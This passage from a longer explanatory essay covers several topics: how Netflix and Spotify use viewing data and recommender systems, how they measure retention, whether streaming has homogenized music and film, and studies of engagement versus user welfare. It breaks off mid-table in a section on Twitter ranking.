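Aridor and his colleagues found that recommendations helped moderately popular titles with a strong niche the most, since proven hits needed little help and obscure titles appealed to few people however Netflix promoted them. In their simulations, Netflix's current recommender system also led members to watch a wider variety of titles than random suggestions, a list of the most popular titles or a system like the one that won a Netflix competition in 2009. A good recommender system can therefore make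 it worthwhile for a commissioner to fund a series that only some members will like. But extra viewing doesn't necessarily keep a member subscribed, because someone who would have switched off for the evening without the series might have come back the next day anyway.

### Looking for early signs that members will stay

Retention is the share of members who keep subscribing. It is closer to what Netflix earns than viewing hours are, and arguably closer to what its members value, but it is hard to test because most members stay in any given month whatever Netflix does. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change, at the usual 5% threshold, a test needs roughly this many members in each group:

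n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share of members who stay each month and d is the change in that share. If p is 98%, detecting a rise to 98.1% takes about 310,000 people in each group, and detecting a rise to 98.02% takes nearly 8 million.

Testing how a series affects cancellations is harder still. Netflix can give a random half of its members a new home page, but it can't easily hide a series from half of them while it advertises the series on billboards and their friends talk about it. The effect may also take a year to appear, and the producers need a decision on a second season much sooner.

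An alternative is to find a measure that changes quickly and predicts who will stay. People who watch more probably do cancel less, but this could be because keen members do both. Aridor mentions research at other streaming services which found that people with more varied viewing had better long-run outcomes. Possible explanations are that variety keeps people satisfied or that satisfied people explore more.

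Three of his Netflix co-authors, Aurélien Bibaut, Winston Chou and Nathan Kallus, had already worked on this problem with Simon Ejdemyr in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024), which compares past experiments instead of people. Each experiment provides estimates of how a change affected retention and a short-term measure such as clicks. If the changes that raised clicks also tended to raise retention, clicks are a useful early sign of retention.

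This approach can mislead because each experiment estimates clicks and retention from the same people. Random assignment will sometimes put slightly more keen members into the group that gets the new home page, and that group will click more and cancel less even if the new page does nothing. In another experiment, the group will get fewer keen members, and both measures will fall. Across many experiments with changes that have no effect, clicks and retention will therefore appear to rise and fall together.

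Covariance measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together, and is negative if one tends to rise when the other falls. If the luck is unrelated to the true effects, then

covariance of the estimates = covariance of the true effects + covariance of the errors

Suppose Netflix has tested many kinds of artwork, and the more misleading images attract more clicks but make members more likely to leave. The true effects on clicks and retention have a covariance of −0.4. Chance differences between the test groups affect both estimates, and if they add 1.2, the estimates have a covariance of +0.8. A researcher who compares the estimates would conclude that clicks are good for retention, and Netflix would choose the artwork that drives members away.

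Larger experiments would help. With four times as many members in each, the contribution from luck falls to 0.3 and the total becomes −0.1, which at least has the right sign. Running more experiments of the same size would only give the researcher a more precise estimate of +0.8.

Another solution is to split the members of each experiment randomly into two halves, then estimate the effect on clicks from one half and the effect on retention from the other. The halves contain different people, so an excess of keen members in one doesn't affect the estimate from the other. One of the methods in the 2024 paper is similar, but leaves out one member at a time. Researchers can also estimate the covariance of the errors from the differences between members within each experiment, and subtract it.

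Even a measure that passes this test has limited use in commissioning. The past experiments mostly changed the service, such as its recommendations or artwork, so they show which early signs predict retention when Netflix changes those things. The same signs might not predict retention when Netflix is choosing between two scripts. As Goodhart's law suggests, a team that must raise the measure will also look for ways to do so that no past experiment tested.

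### Plots for people who are looking at their phones

A streaming service has an obvious reason to want stories that people can follow without paying much attention. If a viewer looks up from a phone, finds the plot confusing and switches off, the completion rate falls. A viewer who half listens to the end counts as much as someone who never looked away. Nielsen's Audimeter similarly counted a television that was on in an empty room.

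Several people in the industry have said that optimizing for engagement affects scripts. Cary Fukunaga, who directed the series *Maniac* for Netflix, said in a 2018 interview that The Entertainment Strategy Guy quotes that he had received notes based on viewing data. He said Netflix could look at a script and predict that "we will lose this many viewers", and he thought the algorithm's prediction would decide the matter in the end. In 2023 the actor and director Justine Bateman told The Hollywood Reporter that streaming services had sent showrunners notes saying a series was not "second screen" enough, meaning that it demanded too much of someone whose main screen was a phone.

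In late 2024, Will Tavlin reported in the magazine n+1 that several screenwriters said Netflix executives often asked for characters to announce what they were doing, so that people with the programme on in the background could keep up. Matt Damon made a similar claim on Joe Rogan's podcast in January 2026, while promoting his Netflix film *The Rip*. He said film-makers now got requests for a big action scene in the first five minutes, and suggestions that they restate the plot three or four times in the dialogue. Netflix executives have denied that the company tells writers to do this.

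These accounts are similar and come from people with different jobs, so some writers probably did receive such notes, but the accounts don't show how common the notes were. Bateman and Tavlin were repeating what unnamed writers had told them, and Damon did not name an executive. By 2026 the idea was also so well known that a writer might have mistaken an ordinary request for a clearer plot for one of these notes.

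Netflix also does not apply any such rule to everything. On the same podcast, Ben Affleck, Damon's co-star, pointed to *Adolescence*, a British drama that does none of this. Each of its four episodes is a single shot, and it became one of Netflix's most-watched series. Repetition is also much older than streaming, since writers of radio soap operas recapped the story for listeners busy with housework.

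Researchers could get better evidence by comparing the scripts of streaming and cinema films of the same genre and budget, and counting how often characters restate the plot. Some viewers may like the repetition because it lets them follow a film while they cook. To find out whether audiences mind it, a service could show different versions of the same film to random groups and ask them about it afterwards.

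### Netflix in 2026

*The Rip* had 136 million views in the first half of 2026, according to Netflix's *What We Watched the First Half of 2026* (2026). Netflix members watched more than 97 billion hours, a record for a half-year but only 2% more than in the same period of 2025. MediaPost's *Netflix Viewing Hours Hit 97B, Q2 Revenue Up 13%* (2026) notes that the Winter Olympics and the football World Cup competed for viewers' time.

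Cobb and Seitz (2026), in *Why Netflix Is Suffering From a Perpetual Sophomore Slump*, reported that viewing of some series had fallen by as much as 75% in their second seasons, and by nearly 60% for *Avatar: The Last Airbender*, an expensive fantasy adventure. Netflix was also making fewer films in the United States. Durand (2026), in *Everyone Thinks They Know How to Fix Netflix*, counted 63 US original films in 2021 and 23 in 2026 by October 30. The total for 2026 was likely to be just over 30, about half the 2021 figure.

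Netflix told staff on October 14 that it was cutting about 1,000 jobs, or 6% of its workforce. The next day it announced that Peter Rice, a former Disney executive, would replace Bela Bajaria as chief content officer from October 26, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Netflix names former Disney executive Rice as new content chief* (2026).

The job cuts are weak evidence of a problem with programming, because most were in product, technology, legal and human resources teams, as Reuters' Jayaprakash and Mehraj (2026) reported in *Netflix cuts about 6% of jobs in biggest layoff since 2022*. The departures of senior film and series executives are stronger evidence. Bloomberg named these executives in *Netflix cuts of film and TV executives hint at programming woes* (2026), published in The Straits Times. On Netflix's earnings call a week later, Sarandos and his co-chief executive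 Greg Peters connected the new leadership with weak viewing in the United States, according to Stout (2026) in *Netflix content shake-up and Q3 2026 results*.

The fall in average viewing per member looks worse than it is. Stout cites an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that the average member watched 66 hours a month in the first half of 2023 and about 49 by 2026, a fall of 26%. But 97 billion hours over six months, at 49 hours a month each, implies about 330 million members, up from about 238 million in mid-2023. During 2023 Netflix stopped many households from sharing passwords. When someone who had been using a relative's account opens their own, the number of members rises and the average falls, even if everybody watches as much as before.

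Stout also reports that churn, the share of members who cancel, was down. If so, retention improved while viewing per member fell, and hours viewed, which were supposed to predict retention, predicted it poorly in those years.

The research firm Apptopia found that the share of US subscribers who didn't open the app rose by 16.6% over the year to the third quarter. This is a relative change, so a share of 20% would have become about 23%. Time in the app was 73 minutes a day, lower than in the previous two quarters but higher than a year earlier. Apptopia tracks mobile apps, so it may miss much of what people watch on televisions.

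Part of the fall in second-season audiences is probably due to luck in the first season, as with the studio that chose the best of 100 forecasts. Suppose ten new series have the same lasting appeal and would each normally attract 10 million viewers. Publicity, curiosity and luck give their first seasons audiences of 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 14, 18 and 25 million. The service renews the top three, which averaged 19 million. Their second seasons average 10 million, a fall of 47%, although their appeal hasn't changed. But luck must have had the same effect in earlier years, so it can't explain why the falls would have become larger.

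The audience for a second season also understates the season's value, because a new season brings people back to earlier ones. The fourth season of the period romance *Bridgerton* appeared in 2026 and drew 100 million views, out of 180 million for the whole franchise. Netflix says viewing of the earlier seasons nearly tripled from the previous half-year. That implies a gain of about 50 million views, and if the new season caused all of it, the season was worth about 50% more than its own views suggest.

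### Was the data to blame?

In The A.V. Club's *Netflix broke itself breaking Hollywood* (2026), Alex Cranz argues that Netflix is suffering because it relied on data above all else to judge taste. Quartz describes a plausible mechanism, in which the films most likely to get made are those most likely to get recommended. Netflix could then miss good series without ever knowing it, as studios can when they reject scripts.

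Cranz's evidence is mostly an analogy with websites that declined after relying on traffic figures. A better example is *KPop Demon Hunters*, Netflix's most popular film. Netflix had no merchandise ready during the film's first few months, so it plainly had not foreseen how successful the film would be. But its forecasts did not stop it from releasing an unusual film, and failing to predict one hit is not evidence that data weakened everything else. Aridor told Kellogg Insight that such hits are rare and very hard to predict, because they depend on people talking about a film elsewhere.

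Durand rejects the complaint that Netflix needs more prestigious work. Netflix has cut its output of US films, but their scores from critics and audiences on Rotten Tomatoes have not clearly improved. Netflix's 20 most-watched films ever average only 60% with critics, and audiences rated *Red Notice*, the second most watched, far higher than critics did.

The top 20 is the wrong sample for this argument, though, because it contains only hits. If Netflix's less popular films averaged 40%, critics would be quite good at predicting viewing, but if they averaged 60%, critics would be useless for that purpose. Durand's comparison also doesn't rule out the data as a cause of bad choices, because a service could choose films badly by ignoring critics, by trusting weak forecasts, or both.

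The remaining explanations have little to do with how Netflix chooses series. Jayaprakash and Mehraj point to YouTube and TikTok, which offer free videos and have much lower costs because their users make the videos. Cobb and Seitz blame competition too, along with confusing release schedules and long breaks between seasons. *Avatar* returned more than two years after its first season, long enough for viewers to forget the plot or lose interest. Cranz accepts that Netflix also lacks franchises to match James Bond or Spider-Man. Earlier in 2026, Netflix tried and failed to buy the studios and streaming business of Warner Bros. Discovery, which would have given it several.

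We can't tell from the timing which explanation is right, because the suspected causes overlap. Netflix used viewing data to choose series throughout its fastest years of growth, so data can explain a slowdown only if Netflix relied on it more heavily later or if the damage built up slowly. Competition from YouTube and Netflix's own membership both grew over the same period, and a company that has already signed up most of its likely customers will grow more slowly whatever it makes. A recovery under Rice wouldn't settle the matter either, because he may change the number of series, the release schedule and the use of forecasts all at once, and an unusually poor year is often followed by a better one.

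Comparisons between series, which Netflix has the records to make, would be more informative. If long gaps between seasons are responsible, the series that took longest to return should have lost the most viewers, after allowing for how popular their first seasons were. If the use of viewing data is responsible, series that executives approved despite poor forecasts should have kept a larger share of their viewers than series with good forecasts.

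Comparing countries would also help. Sarandos told investors that the weakness was mainly in the United States, and Netflix reported its highest half-year of viewing in India. If Netflix uses viewing data in much the same way everywhere, this difference is some evidence against data being the main cause. But American viewers have more rival services to choose from, and Netflix has operated in the United States longest, so it may have less room to grow there.

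## Whether songs, films and series have become more alike

The variety of what companies make, what succeeds and what each person watches can change in different directions. A company like Netflix could, for example, release more kinds of series than ever while its hits became more alike. France's national music centre (CNM, 2023) tracks the variety of music in production, on radio and television, and on streaming services.

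In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) imagine four listeners who each play a different song until a recommender system leads them all to songs A and B. Suppose musicians meanwhile double their output from four songs to eight.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Songs made | 4 (A to D) | 8 (A to H) |
| Songs that anyone plays | 4 | 2 |
| Songs each listener plays | 1 | 2 |

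Musicians make more songs and each listener hears more of them, but half as many songs find an audience.

Economists often measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song has the same number of plays and approaches 1 if a few songs have nearly all of them. In the example it rises from 0 to 0.75. For one person's listening, researchers often use entropy, which is zero if everything comes from one category and rises as listening spreads evenly over more categories. Neither measure accounts for how different the songs are. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* that someone who plays two Beatles songs would seem to have the same variety as someone who plays a funk song and a Gregorian chant.

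### Payment per stream and the shape of songs

Someone who buys a CD pays once, however often they play it. Streaming services pay rights holders according to how often people play each song, as Datta, Knox and Bronnenberg (2018) explain in *Changing Their Tune*. Spotify counts a play after 30 seconds, so a two-minute song earns as much per play as a ten-minute one. Spotify divides a pool of money according to each rights holder's share of plays, rather than paying a fixed price per play.

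Suppose two musicians split a pool of $900 according to their number of plays, and fans listen to each of them for 30 hours. If all their songs last four minutes, each musician gets 450 plays and $450. If one switches to two-minute songs and her fans still listen for 30 hours, she gets 900 of the 1,350 plays, worth $600. If the other musician then does the same, both are back to $450, with songs half as long. But a musician gains from shorter songs only if listeners fill the time saved with more of her music. She earns nothing extra from a fan who plays a favourite song once a day, whatever its length.

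Hit songs have become shorter. Quartz calculated in 2019 that the average song on the Billboard Hot 100 fell from about 3 minutes 50 seconds in 2013 to 3 minutes 30 seconds in 2018. But the average had peaked at over four minutes in the early 1990s and was already falling when Spotify reached the United States in 2011, so payment per stream didn't start the decline, though it may have accelerated it. Hits of the early 1960s were even shorter, at roughly two and a half minutes.

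Song introductions have become shorter too. The music researcher Hubert Léveillé Gauvin studied 303 American top-ten singles from 1986 to 2015 and found that the average time before the singing starts fell from more than 20 seconds to about five. On Spotify, a musician earns nothing if the listener skips the song before 30 seconds, which gives musicians a good reason to start singing early. But only the last four years of his sample came after Spotify's American launch, and people could already skip songs on CD players and iPods before then.

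Lyrics have also become more repetitive, again over a much longer period. In a 2017 article for The Pudding, Colin Morris used file compression to measure repetition in about 15,000 Hot 100 songs. A compression program stores a repeated phrase once and refers back to it, so repetitive lyrics shrink more. Lyrics from 2014 shrank 22% more on average than lyrics from 1960. Emilia Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues reported in 2024 that repetition had grown over five decades in rap, country, pop, R&B and rock.

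Songs can become shorter and more repetitive without sounding more alike. In *Does digitization lead to the homogenization of cultural content?* (2022), Bourreau, Moreau and Wikström used ten attributes, including tempo, loudness, energy and length, to measure the variety of songs in the weekly charts of ten countries from 1990 to 2015. Variety fell during the periods they associate with iTunes and YouTube, then rose significantly after services like Spotify arrived.

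This is evidence against the idea that streaming made hits sound the same, but it covers only the early years of streaming. Many charts also began to count streams around that time, so some of the added variety may be music that people were already playing but the old charts missed, as happened when Billboard adopted SoundScan's sales figures in 1991.

### Background music on Spotify

A more specific complaint concerns playlists for studying, relaxing or sleeping. In Harper's Magazine in 2025, the journalist Liz Pelly described a Spotify programme called Perfect Fit Content, in which production companies supplied tracks that cost Spotify less than ordinary music. She reported that by 2023 more than 150 playlists consisted almost entirely of these tracks. Some of the musicians worked for a one-off fee, and their simple instrumental pieces appeared under invented names.

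Spotify had responded to similar reports in 2017 by saying that it had never created "fake" artists, that it paid royalties on every track and that it did not own the rights to any of them. It also told Pelly that it didn't encourage staff to add the cheaper tracks to playlists. Most of this is compatible with her account, because a company can license cheap music without owning it or inventing the credited artists. Whether managers pushed the tracks remains in dispute.

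Muzak was supplying businesses with anonymous background music in the 1930s, long before streaming. But if Pelly's account is right, the company that chooses a playlist's tracks now saves money each time it replaces another musician's work with a cheap track. Plays are also an especially poor proxy for value for such music, because someone who sleeps through a playlist generates as many plays as someone who listens closely.

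The practice also makes variety harder to measure, because a count of artist names can include the same person hundreds of times. The Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter reported in 2024 that one composer, Johan Röhr, had released music under more than 650 names and that his music had been played about 15 billion times.

### Sequels and franchises

The biggest films have clearly moved towards familiar material. Four of the ten highest-earning US releases of 1989 were sequels, including *Ghostbusters II* and *Lethal Weapon 2*. None of the top ten in 1993 was a sequel, but nine of the top ten in 2024 were sequels or prequels. The exception, *Wicked*, was adapted from a stage musical.

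Individual years can mislead, but a longer count shows a similar pattern. In 2022 the psychologist Adam Mastroianni examined the top 20 films of each year since 1977. Until 2000, about a quarter were sequels, prequels, remakes, spin-offs or other parts of a franchise. From 2010 on, they made up more than half every year. So the increase was well under way before Netflix commissioned its first big series or Warner Bros. licensed Cinelytic's software. Studios could already see, without viewing data, that a sequel to a hit was less risky than an original story.

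Foreign sales are an alternative explanation for the dominance of franchises. Many of the largest films now earn more than half of their box office outside the United States, and foreign audiences may find a film about a famous superhero easier to follow than a comedy that depends on dialogue. But Hollywood's box office in China fell sharply after 2019 and franchises continued to dominate, so their dominance can't depend on access to that market.

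Marketing costs also favour familiar titles. In 2007 the major studios spent an average of $70.8 million on making a film and $35.9 million on marketing it, according to their trade association. If a wide release needs about $36 million of marketing whatever the film costs to make, marketing is 64% of the total cost of a $20 million drama but only 15% for a $200 million action film. A sequel has a further advantage because audiences already know what it is.

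Home viewing may matter even more. DVD sales once helped studios recover the cost of dramas and comedies that did only moderately well in cinemas, but those sales collapsed after the mid-2000s. People also became more willing to wait and watch such films at home, leaving cinemas with the films that seemed to need a large screen. If dramas moved to television and streaming, cinema charts exaggerate the loss of variety. But the Entertainment Strategy Guy found that franchise films also dominate the largest opening weeks on streaming, so the move to home viewing can't fully explain the loss.

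The top 20 films are a tiny fraction of those made. The economist Joel Waldfogel counted about 500 new American feature films in 1990 and nearly 3,000 in 2010. By the network FX's count, scripted series on American television and streaming services rose from 216 in 2010 to 599 in 2022, then fell to 516 in 2023. Neither count measures how much the works differed from one another, but a sixfold increase in films is hard to reconcile with a general loss of variety in what gets made, even if most of those films had small audiences.

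### The digital renaissance

In his 2018 book *Digital Renaissance*, Waldfogel makes the strongest case that culture has become richer. After the file-sharing service Napster appeared in 1999, recorded-music revenue in the United States roughly halved. Record companies predicted that new music would be scarcer and worse. But digital tools had also made it much cheaper to record, distribute and promote a song, and the number of new releases grew.

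Waldfogel judged the quality of each year's music partly by combining critics' retrospective lists of the best albums. He also measured how much people still bought and heard that music, after allowing for the usual decline as songs age. By these measures, the quality of new music did not fall after Napster and may have risen. Independent labels' share of the albums on Billboard's main chart grew from about an eighth in 2001 to about a third in 2010. Many of these albums might never have reached the public when the major labels controlled access to shops and radio.

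Waldfogel and Luis Aguiar then asked why additional releases would be worth much, since companies would previously have rejected them as the least promising projects. They start from William Goldman's remark that "nobody knows anything". If companies can't predict quality, some of the projects they would have rejected will be among the best.

Suppose a label can afford to release only three of nine albums, so it chooses those with the highest forecasts. A listener has time for three albums a year.

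| Album | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast value | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Actual value | 6 | 14 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 2 |

The first three albums give the listener a total value of 24. When production becomes cheap enough for the label to release all nine, the listener can choose albums 2, 5 and 7, which are worth 36 in total. With perfect forecasts, the label would have released those three from the start, and the other six would have added nothing for this listener.

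Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated the size of this effect for recorded music, where the number of new products tripled between 2000 and 2008. They found that this tripling was worth nearly 20 times as much if companies had to choose music using imperfect forecasts as it was if they could rank the music by its actual appeal. Earlier accounts of the "long tail", the many obscure works that an online shop can stock, had considered only the smaller benefit, which assumes that companies know the music's appeal in advance.

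This is a strong argument for cheap production, though it applies less well to films that cost $100 million. It also concerns how much listeners gain, not whether the new songs differ from one another. And listeners have to find the good albums. Someone who picked three of the nine at random would get an average value of 18, less than the 24 from the label's own selection. The more music there is, the more its value depends on what helps people sort through it, now often a recommender system.

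### How recommendations concentrate an audience

A recommender system can help people discover obscure works, but it can also send everyone to the same ones. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, study this with a model of two products, white and black. Without recommendations, each customer buys white with probability p. The system recommends whichever product has sold more so far, and customers accept its recommendation with probability r. The chance that the next customer buys white is then

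p(1 − r) + r, if white is ahead

p(1 − r), if black is ahead

If p is 0.7 and r is 0.5, white eventually settles at either 85% or 35% of sales, instead of the 70% it would have without recommendations. It reaches 85% about 73% of the time, because customers' own preferences usually give it an early lead. Its share ends up either 35 or 15 percentage points from an even split, and about 30 on average, compared with 20 without recommendations, so sales usually become more concentrated.

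Luck matters more when customers have weaker preferences and follow recommendations more often. If customers would choose white 55% of the time on their own, but follow recommendations 75% of the time, white ends up with either 89% or 14% of sales. In the second case, the less popular product takes 86% of the market although nobody's preferences have changed. The same thing happened in the Music Lab, where a song could do well in some worlds and badly in others.

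Fleder and Hosanagar also simulated a market with 50 customers and 50 products. They tested several systems, including a collaborative filter, which finds customers with similar purchases and recommends what that group buys most. Averages over 1,000 simulations were:

| Source of suggestions | Gini coefficient of sales |
|---|---|
| None | 0.72 |
| Collaborative filter that discounts popular products | 0.74 |
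| Ordinary collaborative filter | 0.81 |
| List of the five best sellers | 0.85 |

With the filter that discounted popular products, the average customer bought 1.83 different products instead of 1.67, yet total sales became slightly more concentrated. This happened because people were discovering products that were new to them but already familiar to others. Either filter makes sales more concentrated than they would be with no suggestions, but less concentrated than with a best-seller list.

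A live service also retrains its system on choices that earlier recommendations influenced. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated this loop with 100 users whose preferences never changed. For each pair of similar users, they divided the number of items both had consumed by the number at least one of them had consumed. Two people who have each seen ten films, five of them in common, would score 5/15, or about 0.33.

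Some overlap is desirable, since people with similar tastes should often like the same things. Chaney and colleagues therefore compared each system with an ideal one based on what every user would actually enjoy. When they trained the systems once, users became slightly too similar for a while and then recovered. When they retrained them repeatedly, every system except random recommendation made users more alike than the ideal did, without making them correspondingly better off. The users who got the least value tended to be those whose choices had become most like those of similar users.

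The simulation shows that users' behaviour can converge even when their preferences don't change. But its users already knew, on average, about 98% of what each item was worth to them before they chose it. Someone browsing unfamiliar films knows far less, so a real recommender system can be more useful.

### What listeners and viewers actually consume

Spotify's own research supports part of the concern. Anderson and colleagues analysed listening from July 2019 in a dataset of more than 100 million users. To measure how much songs differed, they built a map from 850 million playlists, placing songs close together if people often put them on the same lists. For the great majority of users, the songs they chose themselves were more spread out on this map than those from Spotify's playlists and radio stations. People whose listening had become more varied since July 2018 had also tended to shift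 towards choosing songs themselves.

The comparison can't show what people would have played without recommendations. Listeners may use Spotify's playlists when they want more of the same and find music on their own when they want something different. Anderson and colleagues acknowledged this. They also did not claim that variety keeps people subscribed, although among equally active users, those with varied tastes were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave Spotify within a year.

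The podcast study by Holtz and colleagues was a randomized experiment. In spring 2019, Spotify showed a row of ten podcast suggestions to 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. One group saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country, while the other saw suggestions based on the music they played.

The personalized suggestions increased podcast plays by 28.9%. Among people who played at least one podcast, each person's listening was narrower on average, with the entropy of their categories 11.5% lower. But differences between people's listening grew by about 6%. The opposite happened in the four-song example, where each listener heard more but all of them converged on the same two songs.

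Personalization also changed who listened to podcasts at all, so the 11.5% figure is not a clean causal effect. Holtz and colleagues estimated that entropy also fell among people who would have listened either way, which is better evidence of narrowing. But the group that saw popular podcasts averaged only 0.077 plays each over the two weeks, and the row of suggestions disappeared once someone had played a podcast. When a person plays only one podcast, entropy depends entirely on its labels. A show labelled both comedy and news scores 0.69, while one labelled only comedy scores zero. Some of the apparent narrowing may therefore be due only to the personalized podcasts having fewer labels.

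Holtz and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar, in which recommendations did not reduce the variety of each person's choices but did concentrate total sales. The two experiments used different algorithms and comparison groups, and they measured variety differently. Holtz and colleagues used categories, while Lee and Hosanagar used sales of individual products. The comparison group in the Spotify experiment was shown popular podcasts, which already steers people towards the same few shows.

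Datta and colleagues studied how streaming as a whole affects listening, using a service that recorded people's music across many apps and devices. They matched 448 people who started using Spotify in 2014 or 2015 with 448 similar people who didn't, and compared how each group's listening changed. About six months after joining, the new Spotify users played 49% more music than expected had they not joined. They also heard 32% more artists and 22% more genres each week.

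Playing more music would by itself account for some of that variety. But the new users also gave a smaller share of their plays to their own favourites, and the 500 most popular artists made up a smaller share of the artists they heard. Datta and colleagues attribute the change mainly to price, since subscribers can try another artist at no extra cost, while people who buy music have to pay each time. The people in the study already listened for about three hours a day and had signed up to a service that tracked their music, so the effect on casual listeners may differ. Those who joined Spotify may also have been about to explore more anyway, though the matching and several checks reduce that concern.

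People can each listen to a wider variety of music and still become more alike in what they play. Knox and Datta, two of the same researchers, studied this in *Platform-Guided Consumption Similarity* (2023). According to a Marketing Science Institute summary, *Does Music Streaming Favor the Mainstream?*, streaming makes listeners more alike and favours the artists that services promote. But it also expands people's listening and leaves the total variety of music they play largely unchanged.

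French research on the streaming service Deezer suggests that the effect of recommendations on variety depends on the listener and on whether an algorithm or a human editor makes them. *Follow the guides* (2021) found that the two could push variety in opposite directions. The research also compared Deezer with radio, which many people would listen to if they didn't stream. According to CNRS News, people who often followed Deezer's algorithm heard more varied and less popular music than most of the FM stations in the study played.

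*Algorithmically Created Cultural Tastes*, a conference abstract, reports that recommendations narrowed the range of genres for people who began with broad tastes and widened it somewhat for people who began with narrow ones. Part of this change could have happened without recommendations, because people whose variety is unusually high or low one month tend to move back towards the average the next. In Anderson and colleagues' data, the correlation between a person's variety in one month and the next was 0.72, which is low enough for this effect to be substantial.

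Coavoux and Aussant (2025), in *Streaming Platforms, Filter Bubbles, and Cultural Inequalities*, used a 2018 French survey covering music, films and series to compare people who used streaming services with people who didn't. They measured variety mainly by the number of genres people said they consumed. Because streaming users were on average about 15 years younger and much better educated, the researchers matched them with non-users of similar age, education, family background, childhood activities and use of technology, among other things.

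Streaming users consumed a wider variety of music, films and series than matched non-users, and the difference was largest for series. Because people with higher social status were more likely to stream, the services also widened the gap between social groups. Coavoux and Aussant suggest that the main cause may be what the services make available, rather than a change in how people experience culture. Their study can't isolate the effect of recommendations, since streaming users also gain a large catalogue at a fixed price.

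The survey also asked which genres people liked. For music and films, the difference between users and non-users was not statistically significant in the main analysis, but it was when the researchers left out controls for technology use. The evidence that streaming users liked more kinds of music and film is therefore weaker than the evidence that they consumed more kinds.

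## Why people engage with what they do not value

People often plan to watch one film and end up watching another. DVD rental by post left a record of both decisions, because customers listed the films they wanted in an online queue and later chose which of the discs at home to play.

*Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) studied 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian company, between March and June 2006. For a flat monthly fee, customers could keep three discs for as long as they liked. Whenever they returned one, Quickflix posted the next available film in their queue.

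To measure how highbrow each film was, the researchers used scores from 145 American volunteers. Each volunteer had rated 60 films on how much they were "wants", which offer mainly short-term pleasure, and how much they were "shoulds", which offer mainly long-term benefit. The difference between the two scores placed a film on a scale from lowbrow to highbrow. The researchers then used features such as genre and age rating to estimate a score for all 17,258 films in the Quickflix database.

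Customers kept a film about 2% longer for each standard deviation more highbrow it was. At the extremes, the model predicted that the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, about a day and a half longer than the science-fiction film *Alien vs. Predator*. Customers also sometimes reversed their own rankings by returning the second of two films first. Among 11,964 pairs of films rented one after the other, this happened 13.3% of the time when the first film was the more highbrow of the two, and 11.3% when it was the less highbrow.

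This fits a well-known pattern called present bias, in which people give extra weight to pleasure they can have now. A person may choose a documentary to watch next week but a film about aliens to watch tonight. Customers might also sensibly save a serious film for the right mood. Milkman and colleagues doubted that this was the main reason customers put off serious films, because the delay shrank as customers gained experience, as it would if they were learning to correct a mistake. In a separate survey of 121 people who had watched films out of order in this way, 64.5% said the lighter film had been more appealing at the time, and 31.4% said they had been saving the serious one.

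The effect is small, though. When the researchers analysed customers separately, only about 55% tended to keep highbrow films longer. Documentaries had by far the highest "should" scores of any genre, but customers kept them only about 1% longer than other films with similar features, a difference that could be due to chance. They kept foreign films about 5% longer, but some of that delay may be due to tiredness rather than temptation, because subtitles need full attention. The records also give only return dates, not whether customers watched a disc or which film they were gladder to have seen.

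### Two selves in one session

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this conflict mathematically. It assumes that the platform wants only to make its users happy, so any harm in the model comes from misreading their behaviour, not from greed.

A person in the model watches a stream of videos. Her reflective self gets an average value v from each video until it has had enough. After each video, it still wants more with probability q. For each video she watches, she also gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. Her impulsive self reacts only to the current video. With probability p, the video appeals to that self and she goes straight on to the next one. Her reflective self can end the session only when a video fails to appeal to the impulsive one.

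On average she watches 1/(1 − q) videos that she wants, followed by p/(1 − p) more that she doesn't. This gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 3 and W is 1, so each video she wants leaves her 2 points better off and each extra one leaves her 1 point worse off. The platform then tries two changes. One makes the videos harder to stop watching, and the other makes them interesting for longer.

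| | Original feed | Harder to stop | Interesting for longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of still wanting more, q | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Chance of an impulsive "next", p | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Videos she wants | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Videos past that point | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Session length | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Welfare | 5 | 3 | 9 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from seven videos to nine, but one lowers her welfare from 5 to 3 and the other raises it to 9. More detailed records of session length would not help tell them apart, because swapping p and q leaves the mix of short and long sessions exactly the same.

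Videos that are hard to stop watching can still make her better off. If p rises to 0.83 but the videos also become more enjoyable, with v rising from 3 to 4, sessions again last nine videos and her welfare rises to 7.

If the platform keeps making the original feed harder to leave, p eventually reaches 0.89. Sessions then last 12 videos, and the eight she regrets exactly cancel the benefit of the four she wanted. Her reflective self decides whether to open the app and can foresee how the session will go, so if p rises any further, she stops visiting and her viewing falls from 12 videos to none. Until then, a platform that tracked session length would have seen steady improvement.

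Return visits are therefore a useful extra clue, which is a reason to judge a service by retention instead of hours of use. However, people can also open an app on impulse. The model also treats the reflective self's wishes as the person's real preferences, which is an assumption. But someone who laughs at a silly video she hadn't planned to watch may be glad afterwards that she watched it.

### What Twitter users wanted to see

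*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's ranking showed people with what they said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

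Both sets reflected whom the user chose to follow, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of the ranking than counting angry posts would. The differences below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means the engagement ranking scored higher than the chronological feed.

| Measure | Difference |
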